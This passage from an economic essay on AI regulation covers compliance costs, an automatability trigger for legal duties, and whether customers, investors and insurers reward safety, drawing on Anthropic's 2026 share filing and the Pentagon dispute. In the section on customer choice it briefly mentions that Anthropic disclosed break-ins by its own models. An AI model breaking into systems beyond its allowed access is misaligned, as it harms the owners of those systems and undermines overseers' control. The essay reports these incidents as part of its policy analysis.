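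The two studies are compatible, because a website can easily start using a small vendor again but can't use one that closed or never opened. The study of apps provides weaker evidence about cause, because the law applied to nearly all apps at once and left few unaffected ones for comparison. It also measures only the law's harms, although some of the apps that disappeared may have been misusing people's data.

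These results are more relevant to the EU's rules for general-purpose models than to the state laws. A day or two of a lawyer's time would use up much of the income from an app that earns $5,000 a year, while a developer with $500 million in revenue can afford a legal department. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations falls between these cases, since it excludes hobbyists but includes companies that can spend $10 million on training and have no revenue yet. At the estimated five people for three months, compliance for one model would cost such a company about $625,000, or 6% of what it spent on training.

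### Duties that begin when AI can do the work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, proposes an alternative to size thresholds. The paper, written by two people from opposite sides of the debate over regulation, suggests that some duties should begin only when AI systems can do most of the compliance work cheaply. It calls this condition an automatability trigger. A revenue threshold ensures that only rich companies pay for compliance, whereas this trigger is meant to limit the cost for every company.

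Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, experts have to test for this by hand, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Under the proposal, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
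- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- Every company can buy it on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily review.

For a company that has spent $10 million on training, a $10,000 test adds 0.1% to that cost. At these error rates, if the tool tested 1,000 models of which ten were dangerous, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag another ten. Experts would then have to examine about 20 models to find the dangerous ones, instead of all 1,000.

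The main danger is that the trigger could delay the law when it is most needed, because an AI system may learn to help design a pathogen before another system can reliably test for that ability. The paper acknowledges this, and also that officials would find it hard to measure how much an automated tool saves. A trigger is better suited to duties that could be delayed with little harm, such as filing routine reports, than to the pathogen test in the example.

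Some compliance work can be automated only slightly or not at all. Software can't guard a data centre. Some safety tests need people to try to misuse a model, because the purpose is to learn what people would do. If a rule makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation can't shorten the wait. AI systems are better suited to running standard tests, following changes in the law, drafting reports and answering regulators' routine questions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* goes further and argues that people could not keep future AI systems compliant by hand at any price, because the systems will change too quickly.

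Small developers would benefit from automated compliance tools only if several vendors competed to supply them. The Institute's paper suggests that regulators approve such tools only when more than one vendor offers a suitable product, since a single vendor could charge what it liked. The vendors might also build their tools on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case some of what small developers paid would go to their largest competitors.

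AI could do much of the work on frameworks, summaries and legal monitoring, which together cost $3.07 million in the estimate for the state laws. If AI cut that cost by 80%, the new entrant's total would fall from $5.07 million to $2.61 million, or about 0.5% of revenue. The audit and the state fees would then make up more than three-quarters of the total.

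## Whether customers and investors reward safety

Developers might pay for oversight that the law doesn't require if it helped them sell their models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks it does, and says his company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors' (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, oversight is partly an endogenous sunk cost in Sutton's sense, and a growing market won't make entry easier for small developers. If buyers are indifferent, developers that skip oversight save money and lose no sales.

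### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering, so the filing deserves more trust than a company's blog. But companies also list remote risks to protect themselves, so a long list doesn't mean that any of them is likely. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

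The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's legal identity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

The prospectus also describes disadvantages of safety measures. Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth.

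A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the cost of such a delay. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). That was about 45% more than in the second quarter, or roughly 13% growth a month. If a one-month delay set back all later growth by a month, Anthropic would earn nearly 12% less in each later month, or about $660 million at the third quarter's level. The real loss is probably far smaller, because customers can keep buying existing models. But even a tenth of that is more than twice the yearly cost of the core oversight team in the earlier invented example. Unlike the team's cost, lost sales grow with revenue, so they don't weigh more heavily on small developers.

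Openness can also put a developer at a disadvantage. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. Anthropic adds that any safety incident, real or perceived, could significantly damage its business regardless of who was at fault. A company that markets itself as careful may well lose more customers after an accident than one that never made the claim.

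Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers probably expected investors to dislike such sacrifices. Investors did examine who would control the company. Before the offering, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but thought the filing could move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. It asked about founder control and the trust that elects most of the board, which affect oversight only indirectly.

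Anthropic's share price can't show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value, because too much else affects it, although SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the AI industry expected the offering to show this. On 18 November, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price the next day. But Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and growth that fast would attract investors almost regardless of a company's safety record.

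A reputation for safety may be more useful in hiring. Jacob Coxon, who later became a whistleblower, joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He considered the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that attracts them with its principles gains an advantage that a small rival can't get from a vendor. A small developer with strong principles could also attract some of them, but it would find it harder to match the pay.

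### Why companies buy from Anthropic

Amodei has a stake in his account of what buyers want, and other explanations for Anthropic's success have little to do with safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, connects slower growth to the end of the "coding era", which implies that programming tools drove much of the earlier growth. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the main concerns in this market. Security here probably means mostly protecting the buyer's own data, and doing that well does not require a supplier to look for criminals among its other customers.

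The third quarter of 2026 is a crude test of whether customers reward safety, because OpenAI had to explain both the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki episode. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. He blames a weak period in the practical quality of Anthropic's models, when people disliked three versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. One quarter is a short time for a large company to change suppliers, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, so buyers had no obviously safer choice. Still, if safety were the main reason companies chose Claude, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI.

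Some safeguards drive customers away. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model. A developer needs stored conversations to investigate misuse, so a customer that insists on immediate deletion is also asking for less oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that AI researchers objected in June to a "silent downgrade" in Fable 5, a safeguard that Anthropic had described deep in a 319-page safety document. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Customers who agree may not believe the company when it says a restriction is for safety. Many buyers also accept a developer that can't monitor them at all, such as the American companies that run cheap Chinese models.

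Buyers may still use safety to decide which suppliers to consider. Suppose a bank rejects any developer with no published tests or security audit, then picks the best model from those left. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all pass, so safety would hardly seem to matter in a survey of the bank's final choice. A start-up without those documents would be rejected before the bank compared models. Safety would then give Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI but would protect both from new rivals. No public data show how many buyers choose this way.

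### How a safer model can earn more

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explains why a developer might profit from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. In the paper's main example, several travel agencies rent the same AI model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay the provider more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

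The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, the agencies add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the penalty for imperfect training. The provider trains on n examples and the agency adds k of its own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general examples suit the agency's work, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as examples are added.

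Two more variables describe competition: m is the number of agencies, and γ, also between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. Where agencies do some training of their own, the paper's formulas imply that competition multiplies total safety training by

((2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

compared with what would maximise the whole industry's profit. With five agencies, γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the answer is about 1.9, so accident costs per sale are 48% lower. Each agency trains more because lower costs let it take customers from the others. If the five made the decision together, they would ignore that gain, since one agency's new customers are another's losses.

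Adding competitors may not always make the chatbots safer. With the same values and a market of fixed size, going from two agencies to five cuts each agency's target for total training by about 20%, because each has fewer sales from which to recover the expense.

The provider may do too little because it gets only part of what its work is worth. Suppose extra training would save each of the five agencies $1 million, and the provider and agencies have equal bargaining power. With a flat subscription, the provider could raise its fees by $2.5 million in total. If it charged by usage, it would get only about $1.8 million, because a higher price per token makes the agencies sell less. Either way, it would refuse to do training that cost $3 million, even though the training would save the agencies $5 million in total. Kedrosky reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of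 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so usage pricing may be the more realistic case.

The model has only one provider, so it can't show whether a safer developer takes customers from a competitor. It also assumes that agencies know how much safety training the provider has done, which real buyers can't easily check. The paper excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The market in this model rewards training that keeps a chatbot from embarrassing its owner, but it gives the provider no reason to pay for most misuse monitoring, because that monitoring protects outsiders.

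### The Pentagon dispute

The US government punished Anthropic for restricting how its models could be used. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and blacklist the company unless it dropped its restrictions, according to Eadicicco and Goldman's *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

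In August, a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

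The contract was worth only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly after February, so any such losses were small compared with its gains, and some customers may even have admired its stand.

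Limits on use differ from testing and monitoring, and the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic evaluating its models. But the appeals court's reasoning could extend to oversight, because a developer that can block a request or close an account can also interrupt a customer's work. A military buyer may prefer a model it can run alone. Anthropic's size also made it easier to refuse the government's terms. A start-up that depended on one government contract would have had to accept them or go out of business long before the appeal.

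### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's own decisions suggest that it doesn't expect customers to reward costly restraint. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop development if a model reached certain abilities before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. The new policy relies more on judgements about how Anthropic's risks compare with those of other developers. Mowshowitz similarly interprets the share-offering documents to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

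In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to let it adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

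If careful developers reliably won more business, a competitor's reckless release would be a commercial opportunity, and neither company would need such an exit. Both seem to expect customers to choose the more capable model. Another reason for the change, unrelated to profit, is that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models and a weaker safety-minded developer.

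Both companies weakened promises that could delay their progress by months but kept less burdensome measures, such as testing models and publishing reports. Customers may be willing to pay for those measures, or the companies may keep them for legal or moral reasons. A smaller developer can copy a published policy at little expense, but it gains no credibility from a promise that its larger competitors have shown they can withdraw.

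### Insurance and certificates

Buyers might reward oversight more if they could compare it between developers. Insurers could help by charging careful developers lower premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurance reduces harm even though insured companies have less to fear from accidents. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

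Trout separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt other people. Buyers can punish the first kind by going elsewhere, so insurance adds less. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. For example, a developer with $500 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage creates an expected $100 million of damage a year. Its owners' expected loss is only $5 million, so they have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If an insurer had to cover the full $10 billion, it would charge at least $100 million a year. A monitoring system that halved the risk would then save the developer about $50 million a year in premiums.

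The same premium could exclude small developers, because it would take 20% of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million but 0.3% from one that earns $30 billion. Trout would prefer the law to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. Developers could not meet the requirement by each setting up their own insurer, because each would still bear its own risk. Trout doubts that such a market would form without a mandate. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

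The policies already on sale cover smaller losses. Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered businesses insurance through Lloyd's of London since 2025 against AI tools performing worse than expected. Trout's employer combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which covers subjects such as security, reliability and privacy. These products can help a small developer reassure a cautious customer. They do much less for outsiders if a criminal uses the model to harm them, and a buyer can't judge how well the developer catches hackers from a low premium for chatbot errors.

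Certificates have a similar limit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lets an outside auditor certify how a company manages its AI systems. Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but it doesn't measure a model's dangerous abilities or the share of attacks the company's monitoring detects. A buyer can use it to reject suppliers without procedures but not to rank those that have them.

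For a small developer, a pass-or-fail certificate may be better than a ranking. If a bank asks only whether a supplier is certified, a company that barely passes looks the same as Anthropic, and Anthropic gains nothing from that bank by spending ten times as much. The certificate then works like an exogenous cost, which more firms can afford as the market grows. A published score would give developers more reason to improve their oversight, but the companies with the most to spend on it would probably score highest.
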